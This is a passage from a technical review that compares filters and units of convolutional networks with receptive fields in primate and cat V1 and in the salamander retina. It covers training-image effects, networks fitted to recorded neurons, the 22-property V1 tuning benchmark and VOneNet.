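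Training images influence opponency in other ways. Randomly shuffling the three colour channels of each image removed most colour opponency but left spatial opponency in place. Networks trained to read house numbers, a task in which colour matters little, also had less colour opponency. Rafegas and colleagues found that the preferred colours of VGG-M units followed the colour biases of ImageNet. Web photographs contain a limited range of colours, so a network's blue-orange preference may reflect its training images and need not resemble any preference in the brain.

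### Colour filters and the staining of V1

Networks can separate colour from orientation without object labels. In *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis*, Grinberg, Hopfield and Krotov (2019) trained filters with a local competitive rule. For each image patch, the filter that matches best moves towards the patch, and one lower-ranked filter moves slightly away. On CIFAR-10, most filters became black and white and responded to edges, corners and spots. A substantial minority detected colour and were less oriented. A classifier on top of these fixed filters had an error of 27.80 per cent, compared with 27.11 per cent for a network of the same size trained entirely with labels.

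Grinberg and colleagues compared the two groups with the blobs and interblobs of V1. Staining for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase shows blobs as small dark regions and interblobs as the paler areas between them. In well-known early experiments, neurons in the blobs responded to colour and not to orientation, while interblob neurons were highly selective for orientation and responded to brightness. Grinberg and colleagues rightly call their comparison "metaphorical". Blobs are places in the cortex, but the order of channels in a convolutional layer is arbitrary, so nothing in their network corresponds to a blob. AlexNet's split across two GPUs is a closer match, since it restricts which filters can work together. The division in V1 is also less sharp than the early experiments suggested, because most double-opponent cells are tuned to orientation.

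The plotted filters do not show whether the colour units are opponent, because negative and zero weights both appear black. Not all networks learn the same two groups, since the filters of AlexNet and ResNet-18 looked very different to Grinberg and colleagues.

### Training first on blurred, colourless images

Newborns have poor visual acuity and little colour sensitivity, and both improve over the following months. Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that this sequence helps create the magnocellular and parvocellular pathways. Cells that develop early would adapt to coarse, colourless input, and later ones to fine detail and colour.

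They tested this with an AlexNet that had 48 first-layer filters of 22 × 22 pixels. They trained the standard version on sharp colour photographs for 200 passes through ImageNet. They trained the "biomimetic" version for 100 passes on greyscale photographs blurred with a Gaussian 4 pixels wide, then for another 100 on sharp colour ones. They repeated the training five times for each version.

For each filter they computed two numbers. The spatial frequency was the average frequency in the filter's grey version, weighted by amplitude. The colour score was the distance of the red, green and blue weights from equality,

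$$m=\sqrt{x^2+y^2},\quad x=R-\tfrac12(G+B),\quad y=\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(G-B),$$

averaged over the most colourful tenth of the filter's pixels.

In the standard network, the filters' spatial frequency and colour sensitivity showed no clear relationship, apart from a few colourless filters with high frequencies. The biomimetic network had many coarse, colourless filters, like magnocellular cells. Its remaining filters varied widely, which Vogelsang and colleagues compare to the variety among parvocellular cells, some of which prefer fine detail and others coarse colour. The pattern also appeared with 11 × 11 filters, with shorter training and when training introduced colour before sharpness.

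The coarse, colourless filters also affected behaviour. The biomimetic network relied more on shape when shape and texture conflicted, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Removing its least colourful first-layer filters, fewer than a quarter of the total, eliminated this preference. In a version for video, the filters that changed most over time were also coarse and colourless, which fits the magnocellular preference for fast flicker. This association was weaker in the standard video network.

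Grey images make it almost inevitable that filters learned in the first phase are colourless. The gradient of the error $E$ with respect to a weight is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w(i,j,c)}=\sum_{x,y}\delta(x,y)\,I(x+i,y+j,c),$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches the filter. In a grey image $I$ is the same for all three colours $c$, so the three weights at each position change by equal amounts, and any difference between them remains from the random start. Blur removes fine detail in the same phase. The informative result is that 100 passes of sharp colour photographs did not erase these filters.

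All four biomimetic schedules started with blurred grey images, and the only control used none. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the order matters or whether mixing blurred grey images in throughout training would work as well. For spatial frequency, a random mixture of sharp and blurred images did work as well in Jang and Tong's networks.

The colour score also treats equal RGB weights as colourless, but the eye does not. A filter that measures luminance as people perceive it needs weights of roughly 0.2 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue. It scores 0.56, more than half the score of a pure red filter with a weight of 1, even though magnocellular cells sum L and M signals in much the same way. Vogelsang and colleagues got similar results with two other colour measures, but both also define equal RGB values as grey. None of the three measures tests for opponency.

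Evidence from people and animals is mixed. Children who gain sight late through cataract surgery start with fairly sharp, coloured vision and have lasting difficulty with faces and global shape. Monkeys deprived of early vision had more lasting damage to magnocellular than to parvocellular units in the cortex. Yet in people who gain sight late, flicker and other temporal vision recovers better than spatial vision, which is surprising if their magnocellular pathway is more damaged. Vogelsang and colleagues also accept that some of the division between the two pathways may exist before an infant sees patterns and be refined by experience later.

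## Networks fitted to recorded neurons

In all the comparisons so far, researchers trained a network on images and then compared its filters with recordings not used in training. Researchers can also train a network on the recordings to predict the firing of particular neurons. They can then compare its filters with the receptive fields of those same neurons. This comparison needs care because a filter is only one step in computing the predicted response from the image.

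### One filter, an adjustable rectifier and a map

Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, built a very small network of this kind. They showed anaesthetised cats rapid sequences of photographs, 75 a second, and recorded neurons in area 17, the cat's V1, and the neighbouring area 18. They trained a separate network with a single filter for each of 168 neurons. The filter slides across the image, a rectifier acts on each of its responses, and a map of output weights adds up the results. Leaving out time, the predicted firing rate is

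$$\hat R=N\Big(\sum_x w(x)\,G\Big(\sum_i c(i)\,I(x+i)\Big)\Big),\qquad G(u)=\begin{cases}u & u>0\\ \alpha u & u\le 0\end{cases}$$

where $x$ and $i$ stand for positions in two dimensions, $c$ is the filter, $w$ is the map and $N$ is a threshold followed by a power law. The map is a Gaussian bump, so a few numbers describe it. The actual filter also extends over seven successive frames. In the version with 11 × 11 pixels, filter weights make up 847 of the 855 parameters.

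The parameter $\alpha$ determines what happens to negative filter responses. For any $\alpha$,

$$G(u)=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,u+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,|u|,$$

so the rectifier mixes a linear response with an absolute value. At $\alpha=1$ only the linear part remains, and the network is a weighted sum of pixels followed by a threshold, the standard model of a simple cell. At $\alpha=-1$ only the absolute value remains, and a pattern and its photographic negative produce the same response, as in an ideal complex cell. At $\alpha=0$ the rectifier is an ordinary ReLU. The network then adds up simple cells that prefer the same pattern at slightly different places, which is how Hubel and Wiesel explained complex cells.

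Nguyen and colleagues had also measured the ratio F1/F0 with drifting gratings for 29 of the neurons. This ratio correlated strongly with $\alpha$ (r = 0.84), although the networks had learned only from photographs. Across all neurons, $\alpha$ ranged from about −1 to 1 without separate clusters for simple and complex cells. A statistical test gave no evidence of two peaks, but with 104 neurons in one area and 64 in the other, it could have missed two broad, overlapping clusters.

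The networks explained 30.2 per cent of the variance of the responses in area 17 and 36.5 per cent in area 18, or 46.5 and 53.9 per cent after a correction for noise. They explained 44.3 per cent for simple cells and 21.9 per cent for complex cells. Complex cells responded less consistently to repeated images, and the noise correction raised these figures to 55.3 and 41.4 per cent, which narrowed the gap.

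### The filter and the reconstructed receptive field

For a neuron with $\alpha=1$, rearranging the sums gives the receptive field of the whole model:

$$\sum_x w(x)\sum_i c(i)\,I(x+i)=\sum_u\Big[\sum_x w(x)\,c(u-x)\Big]I(u).$$

The expression in square brackets is the whole model's weight for pixel $u$. It is the sum of copies of the filter at every position, each multiplied by the map's value there. Nguyen and colleagues reconstruct the receptive field this way, by convolving the filter with the map.

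This field depends on both the filter and the map. Suppose a neuron's receptive field is a round Gaussian with a variance of 5 square pixels. A filter of variance 4 with a map of variance 1 reproduces it exactly, as does a filter of variance 1 with a map of variance 4. The two models make the same prediction for every image, although one filter is twice as wide as the other.

For striped fields the map also changes the stripes. Take a Gabor filter with frequency $f$ and envelope width $\sigma_x$, and a round Gaussian map of width $m$. Their convolution is again a Gabor function, with

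$$f'=f\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+m^2},\qquad \sigma_x'=\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+m^2},\qquad n_x'=n_x\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+m^2}}.$$

The example filter in the first section had $\sigma_x=2$ pixels, $\sigma_y=3$ pixels and a frequency of 0.2 cycles per pixel, which put it at (0.4, 0.6) in the (n_x, n_y) plane. With a map only 1 pixel wide, the reconstructed field has a frequency of 0.16 cycles per pixel and lies at about (0.36, 0.51). Plotting the filter instead of the reconstructed field would therefore overstate the number of stripes in the neuron's receptive field.

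Nguyen and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to both the filters and the reconstructed fields. The fits to the filters were substantially worse. For the reconstructed fields, the Gabor function left a median of only 7.3 per cent of the variance unexplained in area 17 and 9.1 per cent in area 18. Among neurons with acceptable fits, the preferred frequencies from the two methods correlated well (r = 0.77 in area 17 and 0.89 in area 18) but differed by 14.8 and 29.8 per cent. The paper reports higher frequencies for the filters in one sentence but lower frequencies in a later one. The formula above supports the first statement.

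Smoothing accounts for part of the better fit. The Gaussian map averages neighbouring copies of the filter, which removes pixel-to-pixel noise, as convolution with the front filter did in the LGN-CNN. In the cat model, the smoothing is part of the receptive field, so the reconstructed field is the right one to fit, but its smoothness still depends partly on the choice of a Gaussian map.

For complex cells, the reconstructed field describes only the linear part of the response. One such cell had $\alpha=-0.12$, which gives the linear part a weight of 0.44 and the absolute value a weight of 0.56. Its filter looked noisy. A Gabor function left only 4 per cent of the variance in the reconstructed field unexplained, but the network explained just 15.1 per cent of the variance in the cell's responses. The cell fired very unreliably, which accounts for some of the shortfall, but a clean Gabor field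 is still poor evidence that the network captures what the cell does.

In the $(n_x, n_y)$ plane, the cat neurons near the origin lay close to the line $n_x=n_y$, as Ringach's macaque cells did. Farther out, the cat neurons were scattered, mostly below the line, whereas the macaque cells lay above it. Removing neurons with $\alpha\le0$ made the pattern more regular. Few cat neurons had as many stripes as the most sharply tuned macaque cells. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that cats may lack such sharply tuned cells, or that photographs drive those cells too weakly for them to enter the sample.

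### Neurons that prefer corners, curves and crosses

Larger networks can represent a neuron that combines several different patterns, which a network with one filter cannot do. Researchers have used these larger networks to look for V1 neurons that the textbook models do not describe.

Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, used published recordings of 355 V1 neurons in macaques viewing 270 photographs. Their network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and a layer that combined their outputs to predict the firing rates of all neurons in a recording session. On photographs left out of training, predicted and measured rates had a mean correlation of 0.56. The published version, *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019), gives 0.556 after correcting for noise, and 0.69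 for neurons that fired more than five spikes a second.

To find out what each neuron preferred, Kindel and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network predicted a chosen firing rate. One neuron's images showed a centre-surround pattern and another's a Gabor pattern. The images for two others, which the network predicted just as well, were texture-like and not confined to a particular place. The monkeys never saw any of these images. The network was trained on about 200 photographs, which provide little information about how a neuron would respond to patterns unlike them, so the textures are weaker evidence than the high correlations suggest.

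The gain over simpler models is also hard to judge from the 2017 version. A linear model of the pixels scored a correlation of only 0.008, but it had to estimate 1,089 weights, one per pixel, from those same photographs, so it would have failed even if the neurons were linear. In the 2019 version, the convolutional network still did best overall against a wider set of models. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* reports the same ranking for 2,455 mouse V1 neurons, with a separate network for each.

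In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues showed small black-and-white patterns to two awake macaques, 9,500 to one and 4,605 to the other, and imaged the activity of about 2,100 neurons in the upper layers of V1. Some patterns were bars and gratings, and the rest were curves, corners, crosses and combinations of these. They classed a neuron as "higher-order" if its strongest response to the other patterns was more than twice its strongest response to bars and gratings.

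A Gabor filter responds best to a bar or grating of the right tilt and width, so it cannot easily account for such a neuron. In the full set, the second group contained almost five times as many patterns, which makes a high maximum more likely by chance. But for pure noise, the expected maximum of 7,900 values is only about 12 per cent higher than that of 1,600, much less than the required doubling.

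For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues fitted a network with one convolutional layer of nine 9 × 9 filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest response in each neighbourhood) and a weighted sum. They compared it with Gabor models of simple and complex cells, and with generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of pixels or of products of pixels through an exponential. The network scored higher in every comparison, by a wider margin for higher-order neurons. In one monkey, its score exceeded that of the best generalised linear models by 34.2 per cent for orientation-tuned neurons and 52.2 per cent for higher-order ones.

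They then removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. Replacing the ReLU with squaring or an absolute value lowered the score, so the threshold was important. Convolution was important too, since a network of 40 unconstrained units with almost the same number of parameters (881 against 883) did clearly worse. The number of different filters mattered less, as nine filters scored only 20 to 50 per cent higher than one. Even the best networks explained only about half of the variance that a perfect model could.

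### The best layer of VGG-19 and the size of its filters

Zhang and colleagues also tested VGG-19, a network that had not been trained on neural data. They fed it their patterns and predicted each neuron's responses from a weighted sum of one layer's responses. The fifth convolutional layer gave the best predictions, as it had in Cadena and colleagues' earlier study of macaque V1 responses to natural images. The units of this layer prefer fairly complex shapes, and Zhang and colleagues took its success as further evidence that V1 neurons do too.

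However, the early layers may again have done worse because each unit covers so little of the image. A unit in the first layer of VGG-19 covers 3 × 3 pixels, and a unit in the fifth covers 24 × 24, because every convolution and pooling step enlarges the area. At the image size Zhang and colleagues used, about 20 pixels per degree, these areas are 0.15° and 1.2° wide. The recorded neurons had receptive fields somewhat less than 1° across, so a first-layer unit covers only a small part of any neuron's field, whatever the neuron computes.

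Miao and Tong tested this explanation with AlexNet, whose first-layer filters are much larger, and found that its first convolutional layer predicted V1 responses best. When they shrank the input images, an earlier layer of VGG-19 became the best predictor. They concluded that a few nonlinear steps are enough to explain the responses.

The results of Zhang and colleagues fit that conclusion better than their own reading of VGG-19. Their one-layer network, with filters 0.6° wide, predicted the neurons' responses about as well as the best VGG-19 layer, and adding a second convolutional layer didn't help significantly. The higher-order neurons therefore need several filters, thresholds and pooling, but there is no evidence in the data that they need a deep network. The patterns were simple black-and-white shapes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that natural images might require two or three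 layers. Cadena and colleagues trained a three-layer network directly on neurons, and it did about as well as VGG-19.

### Accurate predictions from noisy filters

In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) looked at the filters of the same kind of one-layer network, fitted to the same V1 recordings. The filters were mostly noisy, without recognisable structure, even though a one-layer network that predicts a neuron well should be easy to interpret from its filters.

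With real neurons, it is unclear whether the noise comes from the method or the cells, so Wu and colleagues also built artificial neurons with known filters. Each one summed the rectified responses of one or more filters and added a little noise. They trained the network on 10,000 white-noise images and tested it on another 2,000. Its predictions were nearly perfect for a neuron with a single filter. The image that most strongly activated the whole network resembled the true filter, but the network's own filters were too noisy to interpret.

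Two filters are enough to show how this can happen. Let $s$ be the response of the true filter $c$ to some image and $t$ the response of an arbitrary pattern $n$. A network with the filters $c+n$ and $c-n$ gives

$$\max(0,\,s+t)+\max(0,\,s-t)=2s\qquad\text{whenever } |t|\le s.$$

The pattern $n$ cancels, so for these images the network's output is the same as that of two copies of $c$, even if $n$ is noise, stripes of the wrong tilt or a picture of a face. The outputs differ only for images where $|t|$ exceeds $s$, which are rare if $n$ is weak. A penalty on large weights discourages such patterns, since $n$ adds $2\|n\|^2$ to the sum of squared weights, but training has to balance this penalty against the fit to noisy data.

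Photographs also constrain a filter's weights weakly, because they contain so little fine detail that the weights can vary from pixel to pixel with almost no effect on the filter's response. Wu and colleagues defined noise in filters as excess power at high spatial frequencies, which is the kind that fitting to smooth images would not remove. The lack of fine detail in photographs cannot explain the result for the artificial neurons, because their stimuli were white noise, which contains every frequency equally.

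Wu and colleagues removed much of this freedom by fixing the first layer in advance. They trained a convolutional version of sparse coding on natural images, which produced curves, corners and centre-surround patterns as well as stripes, and used 24 of these filters. Only the later weights remained to be learned. For one monkey, the mean correlations between predicted and recorded responses were as follows:

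| First layer | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| 24 fixed sparse coding filters | 0.453 |
| 9 learned filters | 0.448 |
| 4 learned filters | 0.414 |
| Fixed Gabor and centre-surround filters | 0.395 |
| Fixed Gabor filters | 0.377 |

The sparse coding filters and the nine learned ones look nothing alike but predict the neurons' responses equally well. When Wu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of 24 filters from a pool of 35, the mean correlation was 0.445, with a standard deviation of 0.008. A good score therefore supports the model's overall mapping from images to responses, but does not identify which of many possible filter sets underlies it. The recognisable shapes in the best model came from natural images, and the neural recordings determined only how the network combined them.

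The two kinds of fixed filter were equally smooth and covered similar spatial frequencies, so the lower score of the Gabor filters suggests that they lack shapes the neurons respond to. The table also shows that the difference was larger for higher-order neurons (0.408 against 0.319) than for orientation-tuned ones (0.424 against 0.389). These scores are stronger evidence for complex selectivity than the appearance of any learned filter, because they are based on predictions for patterns that the networks had not seen.

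### Model units and recorded interneurons

Researchers can record from the retinal cells between the input and the output, so they can test the inner units of a fitted network against real neurons. Photoreceptors feed bipolar cells, which feed ganglion cells, and amacrine cells modify the signals along the way. Bipolar and amacrine cells are interneurons, which connect other neurons within the retina.

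McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, trained networks to predict the spikes of salamander ganglion cells. The retinas viewed either white noise or photographs that jittered as if the eye were moving. The network's first layer had eight filters extending over space and time, its second had sixteen filters, and its third computed a weighted sum for each ganglion cell. Predictions improved with up to three layers and then levelled off. The network predicted responses almost as accurately as the cells' variability allows. After training on 25 minutes of data, it outperformed a model with a single linear filter trained on 60 minutes.

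McIntosh and colleagues mapped the units' receptive fields by a form of reverse correlation instead of plotting their weights. Networks trained on white noise had small first-layer fields, about 200 micrometres wide on the retina, while networks trained on natural scenes had coarser and slower ones. The circuit was the same in both cases, so at most one of the two sets of fields can literally describe its parts.

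Architecture also affects the filters. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes* compared a plain convolutional network with one that also had recurrent connections, which feed a layer's earlier activity back into it. On simulated cells with known subunits, the recurrent network's first-layer filters resembled the subunits more closely, whatever the kernel size.

Early comparisons with interneurons focused on the shape and size of receptive fields. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the widths of receptive-field centres in the first layer beside those of bipolar and ganglion cells in a 2016 talk, *Convolutional neural network models of the first stages in biological vision*. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) found in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* that the inner units of a two-stage model had properties like those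 of bipolar cells.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, compared responses instead. They trained a three-layer network, with eight types of unit in each of its first two layers, on the responses of ganglion cells to natural scenes. They also used recordings of 43 interneurons from other retinas during white noise (7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could be either). They showed the network the same noise and searched its 16 unit types, at every position, for the single unit whose activity correlated best with each interneuron, without fitting regression weights.

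The best-matching units correlated with the interneurons about as well as each interneuron did with its closest counterpart in the sample. Retraining from different random starting weights produced units with very similar responses. The filters of the V1 networks were less stable, although the retinal test compared the units' activity, not their weights.

Choosing the best of many candidates raises the correlations somewhat. Most of the recorded interneurons were also OFF cells, and almost any OFF-centre unit of roughly the right size and speed would correlate with several of them. The match is therefore better evidence that the network contains signals like those inside the retina than that each unit corresponds to a cell type. The units' surrounds were systematically stronger than those of the real cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not claim that one layer corresponds to bipolar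 cells and the next to amacrine cells.

The network also reproduced responses to artificial stimuli absent from its training. When a moving bar reverses direction, ganglion cells near the reversal fire a synchronous burst, and the model's cells did too. Networks trained on natural scenes responded to a flash missing from a regular series, but those trained on white noise did not. Networks became sensitive to an object moving against its background only after training on films of swimming fish, because jittered photographs contain no such motion. A network can predict its training stimuli almost perfectly and still lack a computation that the retina performs, if those stimuli don't require it.

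## Twenty-two tuning properties compared across 736 candidate models of V1

In 2021 Tiago Marques, Martin Schrimpf and James DiCarlo, neuroscientists at MIT, tested networks against V1 without fitting anything to recorded neurons. They treated the units of a network layer as neurons, showed the network the gratings and textures that physiologists had shown to macaques, and compared the distributions of 22 tuning properties with published measurements.

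### From a network to a candidate model

Comparing an image classifier with V1 requires choosing which layer stands for V1 and how much of the visual field the input image covers. Marques and colleagues varied both in 13 trained networks, including AlexNet, two VGG networks, three ResNets and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They gave each network four fields of view between 4° and 10° and tried many of its early and intermediate layers. Each combination of network, layer and field of view counted as a separate candidate, for a total of 736.

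Each candidate V1 had between about 10,000 and 3 million units, one for each channel at each position. Because a convolutional channel responds the same way everywhere, the researchers tested only one location, 0.7° from the centre of gaze. They located each unit's receptive field with small gratings, kept the units centred within 0.15° of that point, and rescaled the responses so that the median baseline and median peak matched those of macaque cells (0.82 and 33.8 spikes per second). For each property, they randomly sampled as many units as the original study had neurons, and repeated this 1,000 times.

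Random sampling treats every channel as equally common, so a network could contain every kind of unit found in V1 and still fail to match V1 because it has only one channel of a kind that makes up a third of V1 neurons.

### Degrees, pixels and the choice of layer

Preferred spatial frequencies and patch sizes come out in pixels, and the field of view converts them into degrees. An image 224 pixels wide that covers 8° has 28 pixels per degree. A unit that prefers stripes of 0.2 cycles per pixel then prefers

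$$0.2\times\frac{224}{8}=5.6\ \text{cycles per degree}.$$

A unit that prefers 0.2 cycles per pixel prefers 11.2 cycles per degree if a 224-pixel image covers 4° (56 pixels per degree), but 7 cycles per degree if the image covers 6.4°, as Kong and colleagues assumed. For a macaque neuron near the centre of gaze, 7 is in the ordinary range and 11.2 is very high.

Adjusting the field of view cannot fix every mismatch, because it changes size and frequency together. Suppose the unit responds best to a grating patch 10 pixels wide. At 0.2 cycles per pixel, that patch holds 2 cycles, whatever the field of view. If a neuron prefers 4 cycles per degree and a patch 1° wide, its preferred patch holds 4 cycles. The image would have to cover 11.2° to match the neuron's preferred frequency, but 22.4° to match its preferred patch size.

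Depth interacts with the field of view, because a shallow layer with a wide field of view and a deeper layer with a narrow one can have receptive fields of the same size. For example, Miao and Tong found that the VGG-19 layer that best predicted V1 changed when they shrank the images.

### The main properties

Circular variance measures how weakly a cell is tuned to orientation. If $r_k$ is the response to a grating of orientation $\theta_k$,

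$$\text{CV}=1-\frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

Circular variance is 0 for a cell that responds to only one orientation and 1 for a cell that responds equally to all. For responses of 10, 4, 2 and 4 to gratings at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, the two responses of 4 cancel, the sum in the numerator is 10 − 2 = 8, and the circular variance is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. The factor of 2 in the exponent makes 0° and 180° count as the same orientation.

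Spatial-frequency bandwidth is the range of stripe widths that drives a cell to at least half its peak response, measured in octaves. A cell whose response falls to half its peak at 2 and 6 cycles per degree has a bandwidth of $\log_2(6/2)\approx1.6$ octaves. Because bandwidth is a ratio, it does not depend on the field of view, and neither does the F1/F0 ratio, which separates simple from complex cells.

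Surround suppression appears when a grating patch grows. The response rises until the patch fills the receptive field, and in many V1 cells it then falls. The usual index is the fall divided by the peak:

$$\text{SSI}=\frac{R_{\text{peak}}-R_{\text{large}}}{R_{\text{peak}}}.$$

A cell that fires 40 spikes per second to a 1° patch and 30 to a 4° patch has a suppression index of 0.25. Physiologists attribute much of this suppression to connections within V1 and feedback from higher areas, so Marques and colleagues were surprised to find it in networks that have neither. A unit a few layers deep can produce it with negative weights on the outer part of its input.

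The texture modulation index compares the response to synthetic textures with the response to noise that has the same mix of orientations and spatial frequencies:

$$\text{TMI}=\frac{R_{\text{texture}}-R_{\text{noise}}}{R_{\text{texture}}+R_{\text{noise}}}.$$

V1 neurons respond about equally to the two, so their values for this property are near zero. A network can fail to match V1 here because its units distinguish between the two more strongly than V1 neurons do.

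### The similarity score and its noise ceiling

The score for each property starts from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Kong and colleagues also used this distance for spatial frequency. Suppose the macaque cells fall into a property's four bins in the proportions 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model units in the proportions 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the cells and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for the units, so the distance is 0.2.

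Marques and colleagues divided this distance by the largest one that any model could have against the same data. Here that is 0.8, for a model with all its units in the last bin, so the "ceiled" distance is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The final score corrects for the limited number of recorded neurons:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1-\text{KS}^c_{\text{model}}}{1-\text{KS}^c_{\text{data}}}.$$

The term in the denominator, obtained by resampling the recorded neurons, estimates how far two experiments on the same cortex would differ by chance. If it is 0.1, the example scores 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83. A score of 1 means that the model's distribution differs from the data no more than a repeated experiment would.

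The 22 scores fall into seven groups: orientation, spatial frequency, receptive-field size, surround modulation, texture modulation, selectivity for particular textures, and response strength. The composite score averages the scores within each group, then averages the seven results.

Each score compares one property at a time, so it can miss errors in how properties combine. Suppose that, in both V1 and a model, half of the cells or units are simple and half are narrowly tuned to orientation. If all the narrowly tuned cells in V1 were simple and all the narrowly tuned units in the model were complex, both distributions would match, but no unit would match any cell on both properties. Ringach's (n_x, n_y) plane avoids this problem for width and length because it plots the two together. Two of the 22 properties combine different measures of orientation tuning, but most of the others are single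 measures.

### Matches for every property, but no matching model

For every property, at least one candidate scored above 0.9. The best score was 0.95 or higher for all 22 properties except surround suppression, texture modulation and the sparseness of responses to textures. Choosing the best of 736 candidates somewhat inflates these top scores, but feedforward networks can evidently produce each distribution.

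No candidate produced all twenty-two properties together, and the best composite score was 0.81. Some of the component scores are easy to get. The median candidate scored 0.96 on preferred orientation but only 0.41 on surround diameter, so a composite of 0.81 does not mean that a network has captured 81 per cent of V1.

Candidates that matched V1's circular variance usually also matched its ratio of responses at the worst and best orientations (r = 0.87), as expected, since both measure orientation tuning. Scores for surround suppression and spatial-frequency bandwidth were unrelated (r = 0.04). Candidates that scored higher on preferred patch size tended to score lower on the absolute strength of texture modulation (r = −0.59).

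Part of this conflict arises because properties found together in V1 are spread over different layers in these networks. In several networks, surround suppression and texture modulation increased from layer to layer, while orientation tuning in ResNet-34 became steadily weaker. The layer that best matched V1 in receptive-field size was therefore often not the one that best matched it in texture responses.

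Six simple features of the candidates accounted for 67.3 per cent of the variance in the composite score: the network's total depth, the field of view, the depth and type of the chosen layer, the number of units, and the theoretical receptive field, which is the largest part of the image that can affect a unit. The theoretical receptive field mattered most. Much of the difference between better and worse candidates therefore came from geometry and would be weak evidence of what the filters had learned in training. But almost all the networks were trained on the same photographs, so the analysis could not measure how much training contributes.

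### Classical models and neural predictivity

Marques and colleagues also scored two models built by hand from Gabor filters. The first takes its settings from physiological measurements. It passes the image through simple and complex cells, then divides each response by the activity of its neighbours. It scored 0.90, well above every network. The second was the fixed Gabor bank that Cadena's group had used as a baseline. It has eight orientations, three sizes and three frequencies for each size, and it scored 0.70, below many networks.

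The 0.90 should be discounted heavily, because the model takes its preferred orientations, spatial frequencies and strengths of surround suppression from the same publications that supply the test distributions, and because Marques and colleagues built 80 versions and reported the best. The score is still some evidence for the model, since matching each input setting does not guarantee matching the measured responses, and the test includes textures, which were not used to set the model's parameters.

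The model whose units behaved most like neurons did not rank first on neural predictivity. The adversarially trained network led with 0.43 on an average of standard predictivity measures, which used responses to textures and noise images. The Gabor model with measured settings scored 0.40, the best ordinary ImageNet network 0.36 and the fixed Gabor bank 0.30.

Across all candidates, the composite tuning score correlated moderately with explained variance (r = 0.61). Part of this agreement comes from shared data, since seven of the 22 properties use the same recordings on which the predictions were tested. A plain average of all 22 properties correlated with explained variance at 0.56, and removing those seven lowered the correlation to 0.42.

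The two tests can give different results because regression can discard units that resemble no neuron by giving them a weight near zero, while a tuning distribution counts every responsive unit. A layer with a hundred V1-like units among a thousand units unlike V1 neurons could therefore predict neurons well and still score badly on tuning. Conversely, a layer could match the tuning distributions but lack the particular combinations of position, orientation and frequency needed to predict the recorded neurons.

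### Correlation with human recognition

Marques and colleagues also compared the networks' object recognition with people's. In earlier experiments, 1,472 people had viewed 240 synthetic images for a tenth of a second each and chosen which of two objects each image contained. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's last hidden layer to make the same choices, then measured how closely its pattern of easy and difficult images matched the human pattern. They used 52 models, one for each combination of network and field of view, and took the most V1-like layer of each.

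The composite tuning score correlated with this agreement at r = 0.79, more strongly than explained variance in V1 did. Among the score's components, selectivity for particular textures showed almost no relation to behaviour, and orientation tuning, the best-known property of V1, correlated negatively with it.

The 52 models are 13 networks with four fields of view each, and the four versions of a network share all their filters. The 95 per cent interval for r = 0.79 is about 0.66 to 0.87 if all 52 models are treated as independent, and about 0.42 to 0.93 if only the 13 networks are. The true uncertainty lies between these two estimates.

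If V1-like tuning correlates with human-like behaviour across models, it can help predict which existing networks behave more like people, but making a network's early layers more V1-like would not necessarily make its behaviour more human. A deeper network, or one trained on more varied images, might improve on both measures for separate reasons. Testing whether the early layers are responsible requires changing them while keeping the rest of the network the same.

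### VOneNet

Dapello, Marques and colleagues came close to running that experiment a year earlier, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They found that, among 30 networks, those that explained more variance in macaque V1 also classified adversarially altered images more accurately (r = 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks). They then built VOneNets by replacing the first block of several networks with a fixed model of V1 and training only the layers behind it.

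This model is the bank of Gabor filters with macaque-based settings introduced earlier. The standard version has 512 channels, and each filter acts on one colour channel of the image. The envelopes follow Ringach's (n_x, n_y) data, but the phases are uniformly distributed, without the clusters he found. The model then adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response's mean, which roughly matches how spike counts vary in real neurons.

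Image resolution still limits the filters. At 28 pixels per degree, Dapello and colleagues left out frequencies above 5.6 cycles per degree, or 0.2 cycles per pixel, as in the earlier example. The kernels are 25 pixels (0.9°) wide. A filter tuned to a tenth of the top frequency has stripes that repeat every 50 pixels, so its kernel holds only half a cycle. The block's filters vary far more than those in the first layer of ResNet-50, which has 7-pixel kernels, but the block still truncates the coarsest receptive fields.

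Without any fitting to individual neurons, the block explained 37.5 per cent of the variance in the V1 recordings, more than any standard ImageNet network. With the Gabor settings from Cadena's baseline, it explained 29.6 per cent. Cadena's group had found that a trained network outperformed a Gabor model, but the gap between the two scores suggests that this result depended on their choice of Gabor model.

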